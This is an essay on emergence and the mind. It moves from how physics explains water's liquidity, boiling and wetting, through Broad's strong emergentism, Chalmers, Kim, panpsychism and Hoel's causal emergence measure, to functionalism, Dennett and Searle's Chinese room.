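Comparing two energies makes it unsurprising that water is liquid at room temperature, but does not show that it freezes at 0 °C rather than −50 °C. Cheng, Engel, Behler and colleagues (2019), in *Ab initio thermodynamics of liquid and solid water*, derived the melting point from quantum mechanics. They calculated the energies of many small arrangements of water molecules and trained a neural network to reproduce them. The network let them run much longer simulations than direct quantum calculations allow, and they corrected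 the results for its errors. The simulated liquid closely matched real water in structure, and the method estimated the melting points of ordinary and heavy water well.

The calculation used an approximate form of quantum mechanics. Researchers choose between such approximations partly by how well they have matched past experiments, so the calculation was not a deduction from basic laws alone. *Towards Routine Condensed Phase Simulations with Delta-Learned Coupled Cluster Accuracy* (O'Neill, Shi, Baldwin and colleagues, 2025) used a more accurate approximation, and its simulations came close to reproducing the fact that water is densest a few degrees above freezing. In both studies, researchers derived the liquid's behaviour by simulation, as in Bedau's definition, without assuming liquidity at the start. Physicists have now largely kept Huxley's promise about water.

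### Levine on boiling

Levine uses boiling to show what a complete explanation would be like. Some molecules near the surface of water move fast enough to escape the attraction of the others and evaporate. They exert a vapour pressure, which rises as the water gets hotter and its molecules move faster on average. When the vapour pressure equals the pressure of the atmosphere, large bubbles form inside the liquid and burst at the surface, and the water boils. Water's vapour pressure is about 3 kilopascals at 25 °C and 101 kilopascals, the normal pressure at sea level, at 100 °C. The same account explains why water boils at only about 70 °C on the summit of Everest, where the air pressure is about a third of its sea-level value.

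Levine claims that if we filled in enough detail, we could not conceive of H₂O failing to boil at 100 °C at sea level while the rest of chemistry stayed the same. We can still conceive of some other substance that fills the lakes and boils at 100 °C, because chemistry does not rule out every other way of producing these effects. But a reductive explanation has to show only that H₂O must produce them, not that nothing else could, so the explanation of water in terms of H₂O meets the requirement.

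He also explains that chemists were right to identify water with H₂O because H₂O is responsible for the features by which we recognise water, such as its freezing and boiling points. Finding a lot of H₂O in lakes was not enough, because if everything contained H₂O, as everything contains protons, its presence in lakes would show nothing special about water.

Liquidity may be a less tidy case. Levine suggests in a note that scientists sometimes refine an everyday concept instead of reducing it to something else. Pitch, for example, looks solid and shatters under a hammer, but in an experiment at the University of Queensland it has been dripping from a funnel about once a decade since 1930. To derive liquidity from facts about molecules, we first have to decide whether pitch is a liquid. But once we have said how fast a substance must flow to count as a liquid, nothing about its liquidity remains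 mysterious.

### Why water wets glass but not Teflon

Liquids do not wet everything they touch. Mercury is liquid at room temperature but forms beads on glass, and water forms beads on PTFE, the plastic sold as Teflon. A liquid wets a solid well when it spreads out over the surface. The English scientist Thomas Young explained in 1805 what determines whether this happens, and physicists now write his result as an equation:

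cos θ = (γ_SV − γ_SL) / γ_LV

The contact angle θ is the angle, measured through the liquid, at which the edge of a drop meets the solid. The drop is flat when the angle is small and forms a bead when it exceeds 90 degrees. Each γ is the energy needed to create a square metre of boundary between solid and vapour (γ_SV), solid and liquid (γ_SL), or liquid and vapour (γ_LV). Creating a boundary takes energy because molecules there have fewer or less suitable neighbours to bond with. For water in contact with air at 20 °C, γ_LV is about 73 millijoules per square metre.

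On PTFE, water has a contact angle of about 110 degrees, whose cosine is −0.34. By Young's equation, γ_SV − γ_SL is therefore about −0.34 × 73, or −25 millijoules per square metre. Replacing air with water on the surface of PTFE thus takes energy, so a drop touches little of the plastic. Oxygen and hydrogen atoms on the surface of clean glass form hydrogen bonds with water, and replacing air with water there lowers the energy by at least 73 millijoules per square metre. At 73, the cosine is 1 and the angle is zero. Above 73, no angle satisfies the equation. In both cases the water spreads into a film.

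So far this reasoning runs from the angle to the energies, so it does not yet explain the angle. The surface energies of solids are hard to measure directly, and researchers often infer them from contact angles. To explain why water beads on PTFE, one needs to estimate the energies in some other way. The American chemist Frederick Fowkes did this in the 1960s. He assumed that water and PTFE attract each other only through dispersion forces, weak attractions that act between all molecules. This gives

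cos θ = 2√(d_S × d_L) / γ_LV − 1

where d_S and d_L are the parts of the surface energies of the solid and the liquid that come from dispersion forces. From experiments with other combinations of materials, Fowkes put d_S at 19.5 for PTFE and d_L at 21.8 for water. The formula then predicts a contact angle of about 116 degrees, which is reasonably close to the measured one. The prediction is not exact, but it uses no observation of water on PTFE.

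### A new property with nothing added

Water shows that parts without a property can make up a whole that has it, with nothing added. This refutes the argument that a collection of neurons cannot be conscious because no single neuron is, since the same reasoning would imply that water cannot be liquid.

Mill's rule that a conclusion cannot contain a fact missing from the premises is no obstacle either, because the premises can include how the parts affect one another as well as what each is like alone. A list of the properties of a single water molecule will not include hydrogen bonds with its neighbours, which largely explain why water is liquid. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, gives the example of graphite and diamond. Both consist of carbon atoms, but graphite is soft and black while diamond is hard and transparent, because the atoms interact differently in each.

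The new property also need not appear at a precise number of parts. Rizi discusses temperature, which in a simple gas is proportional to the average of the squared speeds of the particles. A single particle has no temperature, and in a small group the average fluctuates too much to be very informative. By Rizi's formula, the fluctuation is about one part in √N for N particles, which is 10 per cent for a hundred particles and negligible for the roughly 10²¹ molecules in a drop of water. Someone who thinks minds emerge in a similar way does not have to say how many neurons a mind requires.

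But water is only an example of how a property can emerge, and it gives no reason to believe that any other property emerges in the same way. Those who accept the comparison and those who reject it disagree mainly about whether experience emerges that way.

### How wetness feels

The word "wet" can also describe a feeling, which none of this physics explains. When someone puts a hand in a lake, the water wets the skin and the hand feels wet. The feeling does not come from detecting water directly. Some insects have moisture receptors, but researchers have found none in human skin.

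In *Why wet feels wet?*, Filingeri, Fournet, Hodder and colleagues (2014) tested the idea that the nervous system builds the feeling of wetness from cold and touch. They applied cold, neutral and warm stimuli with the same amount of moisture to people's skin, and participants judged the cold ones wettest. The stimuli felt less wet when the researchers temporarily reduced the activity of the nerve fibres that carry signals of cold and touch. These results support the idea but do not rule out some contribution from other signals. They also fit the common experience of washing up in thin rubber gloves, when cool water pressing on the rubber can make dry hands feel wet.

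A surface can be wet in the physical sense without feeling wet, and skin can feel wet when it is dry. The explanations of liquidity, boiling and wetting concern only the physical sense, and would hold even if nobody had ever felt anything. The feeling of wetness is an experience, so it raises the same question as pain does. People who say that mind emerges as wetness does must mean physical wetness, because otherwise they would be explaining experience by pointing to another experience.

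## The view that experience emerges under laws of its own

The physics of water does not explain how wetness feels, and the English philosopher C. D. Broad thought that no future physics could. He concluded that nature must contain extra basic laws connecting arrangements of matter with the qualities people experience. On this view, experience is strongly emergent, meaning that it depends on the brain but does not follow, even in principle, from physical facts about the brain.

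### Broad's archangel

Broad and other British emergentists argued in the 1920s that matter acquires new properties at certain levels of complexity. *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* (Broad, 1925) uses the example of two taps filling a tank. Someone who knows how much water each tap delivers alone cannot infer how much they deliver together, because if the same pipe feeds both, each may deliver less when the other is running. To predict what a whole will do, we therefore need a rule for how the effects of the parts combine, as well as facts about each part.

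We can often learn the rule from other things. A man who has never seen a clock can work out how one behaves if he knows how it is built and has studied springs and rigid bodies elsewhere. Broad calls such wholes mechanistic. A whole made of A, B and C in a relation R is emergent if nobody could deduce its characteristic properties, even in theory, from complete knowledge of A, B and C in isolation or in wholes of other kinds.

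As far as anyone knew in 1925, silver chloride was emergent in this sense. Chemists could learn its properties only by studying samples of it, not by studying silver, chlorine and their other compounds. Broad meant only that the law connecting the elements with these properties might not follow from any more general law. He didn't think the compound contained a mysterious ingredient or behaved irregularly. The same properties appear whenever silver and chlorine combine in this way.

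He then imagined a "mathematical archangel" who can do any calculation and can see the structure of atoms as easily as we see haystacks. If chemistry is mechanistic after all, the archangel could predict that nitrogen and hydrogen combine when an electric discharge passes through them, and that the resulting compound, ammonia, has three hydrogen atoms for each nitrogen atom and dissolves readily in water. He could also predict how ammonia would change the lining of the nose and the nerves behind it. But he could not know that these changes would be accompanied by any smell, let alone the pungent smell of ammonia, unless he had smelled it himself or someone had told him.

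Broad therefore thought that even if chemistry turned out to be mechanistic, there must be laws linking the movements of particles to colours, smells and other sensory qualities. He called these trans-physical laws and expected at least one for every irreducible kind of quality.

Broad treated smells differently from chemical behaviour. A chemical law might look basic only because we are ignorant of microscopic structure or bad at mathematics. Chemical behaviour consists of motions, and we can describe a motion nobody has seen by giving its direction and speed. But nobody could form the concept of blue without having seen it, however long they thought about colour in general. Broad said the same of single shades such as sky-blue, which is more doubtful, since David Hume had suggested that a person who had seen every other shade of blue could imagine a missing one. Hume's suggestion does not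 help someone who has never seen any colour. The archangel would lack the concept he needed even to state the prediction. Broad assumed that such a limit on prediction reflects an extra law of nature, an inference many later physicalists reject.

### How quantum chemistry took away the other examples

Broad's timing was unlucky. Erwin Schrödinger published the central equation of quantum mechanics in 1926, and a year later Walter Heitler and Fritz London applied it to two hydrogen atoms. The equation includes the electrical forces between each pair of particles, and it has the same form whether the atoms are far apart or close together. If the two electrons have opposite spins, the total energy falls as the atoms approach, largely because each electron can spread around both nuclei. At very short distances the energy rises again because the nuclei repel each other. The atoms therefore settle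 at a distance in between and form a molecule.

This first calculation made the bond much weaker than it really is, but later ones were more accurate. In 1968 Włodzimierz Kołos and Lutosław Wolniewicz calculated the energy needed to split a hydrogen molecule, and their figure was slightly higher than the best measurement allowed. Gerhard Herzberg repeated the measurement, and his result, published in 1970, agreed with the calculation. Broad had written that nothing we know about hydrogen apart from oxygen gives us the least reason to expect the two to combine. That was a fair description of chemistry in 1925, but quantum mechanics then supplied the general rule of composition that he thought was missing.

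Later discoveries also undermined the biological examples. Broad had suggested that the power to reproduce might be a basic characteristic of living things, but the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953 showed how cells could copy hereditary information by ordinary chemistry. The American philosopher Brian McLaughlin has argued that British emergentism was coherent, and that evidence from advances like these ended it, rather than any philosophical refutation.

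Some dispute about chemistry remains. Acetone and propionaldehyde are different substances, yet they consist of the same atoms in the same proportions, so the full quantum equation for their particles is the same. The philosopher Robin Hendry objects that chemists usually put the positions of the nuclei into their calculations by hand, and so partly assume the structures they claim to derive. A natural reply is that both arrangements are stable, and the way the atoms came together determines which one we find.

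Nothing comparable has happened with the smell of ammonia. Physiologists know far more about smell than they did in 1925, and in 1991 Linda Buck and Richard Axel described a family of receptor genes. But these discoveries do not affect Broad's example, because he already assumed that his archangel knew everything that happens in the nose and the nerves.

### Chalmers and psychophysical laws

In the workshop text *Varieties of Emergence* (2002), Chalmers accepts Broad's conclusion about experience but not his other conclusions. He repeated the argument in *Strong and weak emergence* (2006). He thinks consciousness is the one clear case of strong emergence. One of his reasons is that a colour-blind scientist with complete physical knowledge of brains could not deduce what it is like to see red. He also thinks it is coherent to suppose a world physically identical to ours whose inhabitants,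 whom philosophers call zombies, have no experience.

Chalmers sets a stricter test for strong emergence than Broad did. Broad asked what the archangel could deduce from the properties of parts and the laws they obey elsewhere. Chalmers's imaginary calculator also knows where every particle is at every moment, so it could work out where all the molecules are even if the laws of chemistry did not follow from those of physics. In that case, chemical facts would count as emergent by Broad's test but not by Chalmers's. Chalmers thinks that if the calculator were also told every fact about consciousness, it could deduce all other facts about the world, including those of biology and economics.

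Chalmers still expects experience to depend reliably on the brain, so that an exact duplicate of a person's brain state would have the same experience. But he thinks this is true only because of the laws of our world, and that under other laws the same brain state could occur without any experience. Since the laws of physics do not connect brain states to experience, he adds fundamental psychophysical laws that do.

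Suppose scientists found a law stating exactly which patterns of activity go with pain. It would explain why a patient hurts at one moment and not the next. We could also use it to determine whether an octopus with the same pattern is in pain, the kind of question Levine thought we could not answer about his hydraulic aliens. But the law would not explain why that pattern hurts. Similarly, Newton's law of gravitation explains the tides and the Moon's orbit but not why masses attract each other. On this view, the answer to Levine's question about C-fibres is that the connection is a law of nature, with no deeper reason for it.

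*Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism* (DeBrota and List, 2026) discusses Chalmers's comparison between experience and James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetism. Newton's mechanics had no place for electric and magnetic properties, so physicists had to add them as basic properties. Chalmers thinks we should add experience in the same way. The precedent shows that adding basic properties can be good science. But Maxwell could calculate the speed of light from electrical and magnetic measurements, and nobody has yet found a psychophysical law that yields a comparable prediction.

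Such laws might also seem strange compared with the other laws we know. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart complained in 1959 that they would tie simple sensations to configurations of perhaps billions of neurons, whereas basic laws usually concern simple things. His objection resembles Levine's point that we expect brute facts only at the lowest level of nature. It is particularly strong against Broad, who needed many separate laws. Chalmers hopes for a few simple ones, and in 1995 he speculated that experience might accompany information wherever information occurs. A law like that would have a less odd form, but it might imply that even a thermostat has some experience. Chalmers was willing to consider that possibility.

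DeBrota and List worry instead that even a complete account of who has which experiences, with the laws behind them, would describe the world from nobody's point of view. It would include the fact that List is seeing a beige computer screen at a certain time, but not the fact he expresses by saying "I am seeing a beige screen right now". They suggest that reality may contain irreducibly first-personal facts. On the usual view, as they acknowledge, the two sentences report one fact in different words. Even if DeBrota and List are right, their objection counts against most physicalist theories as much as against Chalmers's.

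### Kim's exclusion argument

Strong emergentists also have to say what effects experiences have. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim pressed this question from the 1990s onwards with his exclusion argument. Suppose a man has a headache and reaches for an aspirin. Strong emergentists believe that the headache arises from a state of his brain but is distinct from it. Kim adds the principle that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause, known as the causal closure of the physical. The movement of the man's arm is a physical event, so something physical, presumably the brain state, is enough to produce it. An event can have two separate sufficient causes, as when two bullets reach a man's heart at the same instant, but this is rare, and it would be absurd to suppose that it happens every time anyone acts on a feeling. Kim's argument therefore concludes that if the headache is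 distinct from the brain state, it does not cause the arm to move.

The same argument applies even if the headache causes only other mental states, such as worry. If worry also arises from the brain, the headache could produce it only by producing the brain state that worry arises from.

A strong emergentist can deny closure. *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence* (Wilson, 2024) summarises Wilson's book defending two kinds of emergence. A weakly emergent feature has only some of the causal powers of the physical state it depends on, so the two do not compete. A strongly emergent feature has a new power that the physical state lacks. Wilson holds that both kinds are possible in principle and accepts that strong emergence is incompatible with physicalism. In the book she argues that free will is an actual case of strong emergence, but she is more cautious about consciousness.

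Wilson's position is coherent, but applying it to headaches implies that some events in the brain will depart from what physics alone predicts. According to the website Closer to Truth's entry on emergence, the physicist Paul Davies thinks strong emergence cannot work in any system whose microscopic laws already determine everything that happens. He has looked for loopholes, including the indeterminism of quantum mechanics. Chalmers also thinks quantum mechanics is where an emergent property is most likely to affect matter. On some interpretations, a quantum system evolves smoothly until someone measures it and then jumps into a definite state, but nobody has settled what counts as a measurement. In 2022 Chalmers and Kelvin McQueen developed an old proposal that consciousness triggers the jump, which would give experience a physical effect. But if the outcomes of the jumps still follow the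 standard probabilities, it is hard to see how a headache could make someone reach for an aspirin rather than something else.

Watson, in a doctoral thesis on emergence, objects that Kim uses "sufficient" in more than one sense, and the word does leave room for ambiguity. A brain state could be sufficient for the arm's movement because it produces the headache under a psychophysical law and the headache then moves the arm. The physical cause would suffice, and the headache would still have an effect. But the brain state would be sufficient only given all the laws of nature, not the laws of physics alone. A physicist who knew nothing about headaches would predict the wrong movement, so this reply also requires physics to be incomplete.

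The remaining option is to accept that experiences have no physical effects. This faces the difficulties already discussed with Huxley's steam whistle. Chalmers allows for this option by distinguishing emergent qualities from emergent behaviour, since nature might contain the qualities without the behaviour. Kim ended up close to this position in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005), where he concluded that the intrinsic feel of an experience resists reduction and therefore has no effects.

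### Strawson and the combination problem

The British philosopher Galen Strawson objects to the idea of a brute psychophysical law, regardless of what experiences cause. In *Realistic Monism* (2006) he argues that when one thing emerges from another, something about the underlying thing must account for what emerges. Liquidity meets this condition because the way molecules move and attract one another accounts for it. He thinks experience could not arise in this way from wholly unfeeling matter, any more than extended things could arise from things with no spatial properties. If experience arose with nothing about the matter to account for it, he argues, it would be a miracle every time.

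Broad saw nothing miraculous in emergence. He wrote that a law linking levels is as good as any other because we can use it to predict and control things, although we must observe a case before we can discover it. An emergentist can add Hume's point that nobody could tell just by looking at one billiard ball how it will affect another. If every basic law is brute in this sense, it is unfair to demand more of psychophysical laws. Strawson is right that strong emergence does not make experience intelligible, but its defenders never claimed that it did. His argument works only against someone who already believes that even nature's basic laws must be intelligible.

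Strawson concludes that at least some of the basic constituents of matter have experience. He thinks it unlikely that these constituents come in two radically different kinds, so he supposes that they all have experience, a view called panpsychism. Panpsychism requires only that electrons have some very simple experience, not that they think or worry.

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, similarly object to emergence, calling it a "magical step" from matter to mind. They go further than Strawson by taking experience to be the basis of reality and matter to be how experience appears from outside. They also hold that only living, self-maintaining systems are conscious subjects. Their view avoids deriving experience from unfeeling matter, but they still have to explain why only living systems are subjects. They list the formation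 of such individuals as the main challenge for their view.

Panpsychists have to explain how many tiny experiences make up one large one, which is called the combination problem. In William James's classic illustration from 1890, twelve men are each told one word of a twelve-word sentence. However closely the men stand together, and however hard each thinks of his word, nobody is thinking of the whole sentence. Particles with experiences of their own would seem to be in the same position. A brain made of them would contain many subjects, and it is unclear why there should also be a single person who sees a room and hears a voice in it at the same time.

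The philosopher William Seager suggests that the small experiences merge into a new one and cease to exist separately. He compares this to a black hole, which in classical physics keeps the total mass, charge and spin of what fell in but none of its other details. Even if experiences do merge, a panpsychist would still have to explain when this happens, and why it happens in brains but apparently not in tables. If the answer is a basic law, the panpsychist is relying on something very like what Strawson objected to, though the law would at least produce experiences from other experiences rather than from matter that has none.

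### Hoel's measure of causal emergence

Many scientists who write about emergence reject new basic laws. Rizi argues that life and mind are puzzling because they are an especially complex kind of emergence, and that they are compatible with physicalism. He points out that living systems store information about their past, which can make their behaviour impractical to compute from the bottom up. He also wants to make emergence measurable and mentions causal strength as one possible sign of it.

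The American neuroscientist Erik Hoel, with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi, proposed such a measure in 2013, called effective information. An experimenter sets a system to each of its possible states equally often and records which state comes next. Effective information is the average number of bits that the next state provides about the chosen state. It is high when different causes reliably lead to different effects.

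One of Hoel's examples is a system with four states. From any of the first three, it moves at random to one of those three, possibly the same one. Once in the fourth, it stays there. The table gives the probability of each next state.

```
              next state
              1      2      3      4
from 1       1/3    1/3    1/3     0
from 2       1/3    1/3    1/3     0
from 3       1/3    1/3    1/3     0
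from 4        0      0      0      1
```

If the experimenter chooses each state a quarter of the time, all four are equally likely to come next, which gives an uncertainty of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Part of this is noise that has nothing to do with the choice. After any of the first three states, the uncertainty about what follows is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, and after the fourth it is zero. Subtracting the average noise gives

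effective information = 2 − (3/4 × 1.585) ≈ 0.81 bits

We can group the first three states as A and call the fourth B. A always leads to A and B always leads to B, so there is no noise. The experimenter chooses between two equally likely options, so the effective information is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. The coarser description therefore has more effective information than the detailed one. Hoel calls this causal emergence, and he and his colleagues offered it as an answer to people who, like Kim, think that all causation happens at the lowest level.

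The extra 0.19 bits come entirely from a change in how the experimenter divides the trials among the states. In the detailed version the fourth state gets a quarter of the trials, but after the grouping it gets half. If A still got three quarters of the trials and B one quarter, the grouped system would also score 0.81 bits. If the experimenter had given the fourth state half of the trials in the detailed version, that version would also have scored 1 bit. In 2017 Hoel treated a coarse description as a code that makes better use of a system's capacity to carry information from causes to effects. That is a reasonable way to understand the example, but the detailed system already had that capacity. So the example doesn't show that the grouped states have a causal power that their members lack, which Wilson's strong emergence would require.

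Nothing in the example is strongly emergent in Chalmers's sense either, because anyone can work out the behaviour of A and B from the table. The score depends only on the probabilities of moving from state to state, so it would be the same for a board game in which a die moves a counter among three squares and a fourth square traps any counter placed there. To infer from such a score that a system feels anything, we would need a further principle that certain causal structures come with experience. Tononi's integrated information theory includes such a principle. If one were correct, measures like Hoel's might help to settle whether experience goes with single neurons or with larger groups of them.

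## The view that mind is computation

A system's score on Hoel's measure doesn't depend on what the system is made of. People who think of the mind as a program believe something similar about minds. They think a mind depends on how a system's states lead to one another, and that neurons are only one kind of part that could produce those states. The broader theory behind this view is functionalism, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the most familiar or "received" view among philosophers of mind and cognitive scientists.

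### A drinks machine with two states

A machine table lists the fixed rules by which a computer goes from state to state. For every combination of a state and an input, the table gives an output and the next state. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) uses the example of a machine that sells a drink for ten cents and accepts nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents).

```
           in state S1                  in state S2
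nickel     no output, go to S2          give a drink, go to S1
dime       give a drink, stay in S1     give a drink and a nickel, go to S1
```

Suppose the machine is in S1. If a customer puts in a nickel, they get nothing, but the machine moves to S2. A second nickel then produces a drink and returns the machine to S1. If the second coin is a dime, the customer has paid fifteen cents, so they get a drink and a nickel in change. A nickel has different effects in the two states, so you can't predict what the machine will do from the latest coin alone. S2 records the five cents the machine has already received.

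In *The Mind-Body Problem*, the American philosopher Jerry Fodor (1981) contrasts this machine with one that takes only dimes. The dime machine needs just one state, and we can describe it completely by saying that a dime goes in and a drink comes out. This description would satisfy a behaviourist, who wants to describe minds entirely in terms of stimuli and responses. A complete description of the machine that takes nickels must also mention its internal states.

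We can't explain S1 without mentioning S2, or S2 without mentioning S1, but we can avoid circularity by defining both at once. A machine is in S1 if it has two states that are related to coins, drinks and each other as the table describes, and it is in the one where a nickel produces nothing. This definition leaves open what the states consist of, so S2 might be a lowered lever in one machine and an electric charge in another. Fodor allows that even a machine made of ectoplasm, the ghostly substance of Victorian séances, could have these states if ectoplasm existed and behaved in the right way.

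Real computers have many more states but work on the same principle. In 1936 the English mathematician Alan Turing described a machine that follows a finite table of rules and has an unlimited tape divided into squares. It can only scan a square, erase or print a symbol, move the tape and change state. Yet as far as anyone knows, machines of this kind can carry out any well-defined computation on symbols. So if thinking consists of such computations, a mechanism can think.

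### From the drinks machine to pain

Block uses a deliberately simple theory to show how pain can be defined in the same way as S1. In this theory, skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and makes people say "ouch", and worry makes them wrinkle their brows. We can then define pain without using the words "pain" or "worry". A person is in pain if they are in a state that is caused by skin damage and causes both "ouch" and a second state, which causes brow wrinkling. A realistic theory would include far more connections. For example, a headache makes people take aspirin only if they want the headache to go away and believe that aspirin will help.

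Behaviourists had trouble with cases like the aspirin. They tried to define a desire for ice cream as a tendency to reach for ice cream when someone offers it. But Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, objects that a person who wants ice cream won't reach for it if they think it is axle grease, or if their desire to lose weight is stronger. Functionalists can include such beliefs and competing desires in the definition. They also treat mental states as real causes of behaviour, whereas many behaviourists thought being in pain was only being disposed to behave in certain ways.

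The American philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the best-known early statement of functionalism in a 1967 paper, reprinted as *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975). The paper proposes that pain is a functional state of a whole organism. Living things are less predictable than drinks machines, so his tables give the probability of each next state and each movement. To feel pain, an organism would need something like preferences, an ability to learn from experience, and sensors that normally signal damage to its body. It is in pain when the sensors send certain signals, which it strongly prefers not to receive. Putnam added a rule that no such organism can be made of parts that are themselves organised in this way, because he did not want to count a swarm of bees as a single creature in pain.

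Putnam offered this as a scientific hypothesis about what pain is, like the discovery that water is H₂O. Armstrong and the American philosopher David Lewis thought instead that we can find pain's functional role by reflecting on what the word "pain" means.

Computational functionalists believe that the organisation that matters for having a mind is computational, so any system that runs the right program has a mind, including experiences. Other functionalists could believe that some of the relevant causes and effects are chemical and that no program could reproduce them. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, describe computational functionalism, the stronger view, as popular among computer scientists but not universally accepted.

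### Multiple realisability

If a state's relations to coins, drinks and S1 are all that make it S2, then anything with a state that has those relations has S2. A mechanical drinks machine and an electronic one can therefore be in the same state, a possibility philosophers call multiple realisability. If pain is also a functional state, creatures with very different bodies can all feel pain.

Putnam used it to attack the identity theory, on which pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain. The identity theorist has to find a state that occurs in every creature that feels pain, including mammals, reptiles, octopuses and any aliens that do, and in no creature that doesn't. The theory also covers every other mental state, so it would fail if even one, such as hunger, had a different physical basis in octopuses and in mammals. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that some mental state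 differs in this way.

For the argument to work, there must be no physical property that all possible realisations of a state share and that nothing else has. Showing that different materials can do the same job does not establish this. Block notes that wood and metal can have the same temperature, yet temperature is still a physical property, because their molecules can have the same average kinetic energy. The requirement does seem to hold for S2. It is hard to think of anything physical that a lowered lever shares with an electric charge but not with countless things that are not in S2.

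Brains may differ from one another less than levers differ from charges. Putnam noted that octopuses and mammals independently evolved very similar eyes, and allowed that evolution might also have arrived at the same physical basis for pain more than once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers now argue that the identity theory may exclude fewer creatures than its critics assumed. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale, for instance, argued in 1999 that neuroscientists regularly match up brain areas across species despite many differences in detail. If brain states are classified as loosely as mental states, humans and octopuses might share both.

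The argument also relies on knowing that octopuses feel pain. We judge this largely from their behaviour, and Levine thought behaviour was not enough to settle whether his hydraulic aliens feel pain. Multiple realisability is therefore much easier to defend for memory or hunger, understood as states that guide behaviour, than for the way hunger feels.

### How computation explains mental abilities

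Psychologists have sometimes explained an ability by assuming a part of the mind that already has it, such as an inner viewer who sees by looking at images. Computational explanations avoid this by breaking an ability down into simpler operations, and those into still simpler ones. The breakdown ends with operations that Block calls "so stupid" that nobody could accuse the theorist of assuming intelligence to explain it.

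Reasoning is the clearest example. Suppose a machine stores the sentences "The keys are in the car or the kitchen" and "The keys are not in the car". Its rule is to write down Q whenever it has sentences of the form "P or Q" and "not P". The machine can follow this rule by matching the shapes of the symbols, without any access to facts about keys. But if the two stored sentences are true, the new one, "The keys are in the kitchen", must also be true. This shows how a purely physical process can conform to logic, which had been hard to understand when people thought of reasoning as the work of a soul.

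Computations can also find the edges of objects in an image. Suppose a row of light sensors gives the brightness readings 10, 10, 10, 80, 80, 80. Subtracting each number from the next gives 0, 0, 70, 0, 0, and the 70 marks a likely edge. Many cells in the retina make a similar comparison, responding most strongly when the centre of a small patch of the visual field is brighter or darker than its surroundings. Further computations can combine edges into outlines and compare the outlines with stored shapes.

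A simple rule can likewise guide a hand to a cup. If the hand starts 16 centimetres away and moves half the remaining distance at each step, it will be 8, 4, 2 and then 1 centimetre away. If someone moves the cup, the next measurement will be different and the hand will change course.

These examples are simple, but the computational theorist can write down the steps and build a machine that follows them, which Cabanis could not do. The account needs no special substance or new laws of nature. It explains why du Bois-Reymond found no link between intelligence and the weight of the brain, since on this view intelligence depends on how the parts work together. It also avoids the problem of the idle product. When a drinks machine is in S2, the lowered lever makes the next nickel release a drink, so the state has effects without any non-physical force.

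### Dennett on programming and speed

Searle thinks that programming a mindless object could never be enough to give it a mind. In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) replies that to program an object is to change which of its states follows which, and under what conditions, and he thinks this is exactly what could give it a mind. He agrees that a program lying on a shelf can't do anything, even add two and two. But a running program is a physical process, and it can guide a body that sees, talks, decides and acts. He thinks these powers of control are the powers of the brain that matter.

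On this account the material matters only because it affects speed. Dennett imagines two machines that run the same program, one of them a million times slower because it is made of beer cans and string. Only the fast one can steer a body through the world. If it needs half a second to react to a ball, the slow one needs almost six days. Dennett would be willing to call the fast machine literally a mind, but not the slow one. He means speed relative to the surroundings, so the slow machine would do just as well in a world where everything else was also a million times slower.

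Dennett suspected that only living brains are fast enough. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski had estimated that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, 100,000 times as many as the parallel computers of the time. Single neurons might do even more if they computed with the molecules inside them, though Dennett's colleagues in neuroscience gave him reasons to doubt this. He was prepared to bet that if he ever met anything as quick and clever as C-3PO, the robot in *Star Wars*, an organic brain would be controlling it.

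The bet looks worse today. Supercomputers reached 10¹⁵ calculations per second in 2008 and 10¹⁸ in 2022, although nobody knows how many of these calculations equal the work of a neuron. Programs can also hold fluent conversations in real time. But Dennett had already said his main claim did not depend on the bet. If silicon turns out to be fast enough, his view implies that what a mind runs on would no longer matter.

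Dennett's argument works if having a mind is a matter of controlling behaviour in the right way, but it gives no independent reason to think that experience is a matter of such control. Someone could suppose that the beer cans feel pain very slowly, or that the fast machine reacts in half a second and feels nothing, without contradicting anything he says about control.

### Searle's Chinese room

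Searle aimed his thought experiment at programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program answers that he did not. The story doesn't say so, but the program can draw on stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understands the story.

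Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He receives a second batch, then a third, along with rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes and for handing certain symbols back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions and the symbols he returns answers. In time his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English about English stories, which he does understand. With the Chinese, he is only running a program and understands none of it, so he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

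He later set out the argument in a few steps, which Dennett quotes. In slightly simplified form they are:

- Programs are purely formal, or syntactic, meaning that they handle symbols only by their shapes.
- Syntax is not sufficient by itself for semantics, or meaning.
- Minds have contents, so thoughts mean something.
- Therefore, having a program is not sufficient for having a mind.

Searle uses the Chinese room to support his claim that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. He accepts that machines can think, because he regards brains as machines, and he accepts that an artificial machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain.

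The most common objection, called the **systems reply**, is that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man does not. The system includes the man, the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and do all the work in his head, even outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

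A defender might then say that the man contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle replies that the two are not remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. He adds that if a program with suitable inputs and outputs were enough for understanding, we might have to say that the stomach understands too, because we can describe digestion as information processing.

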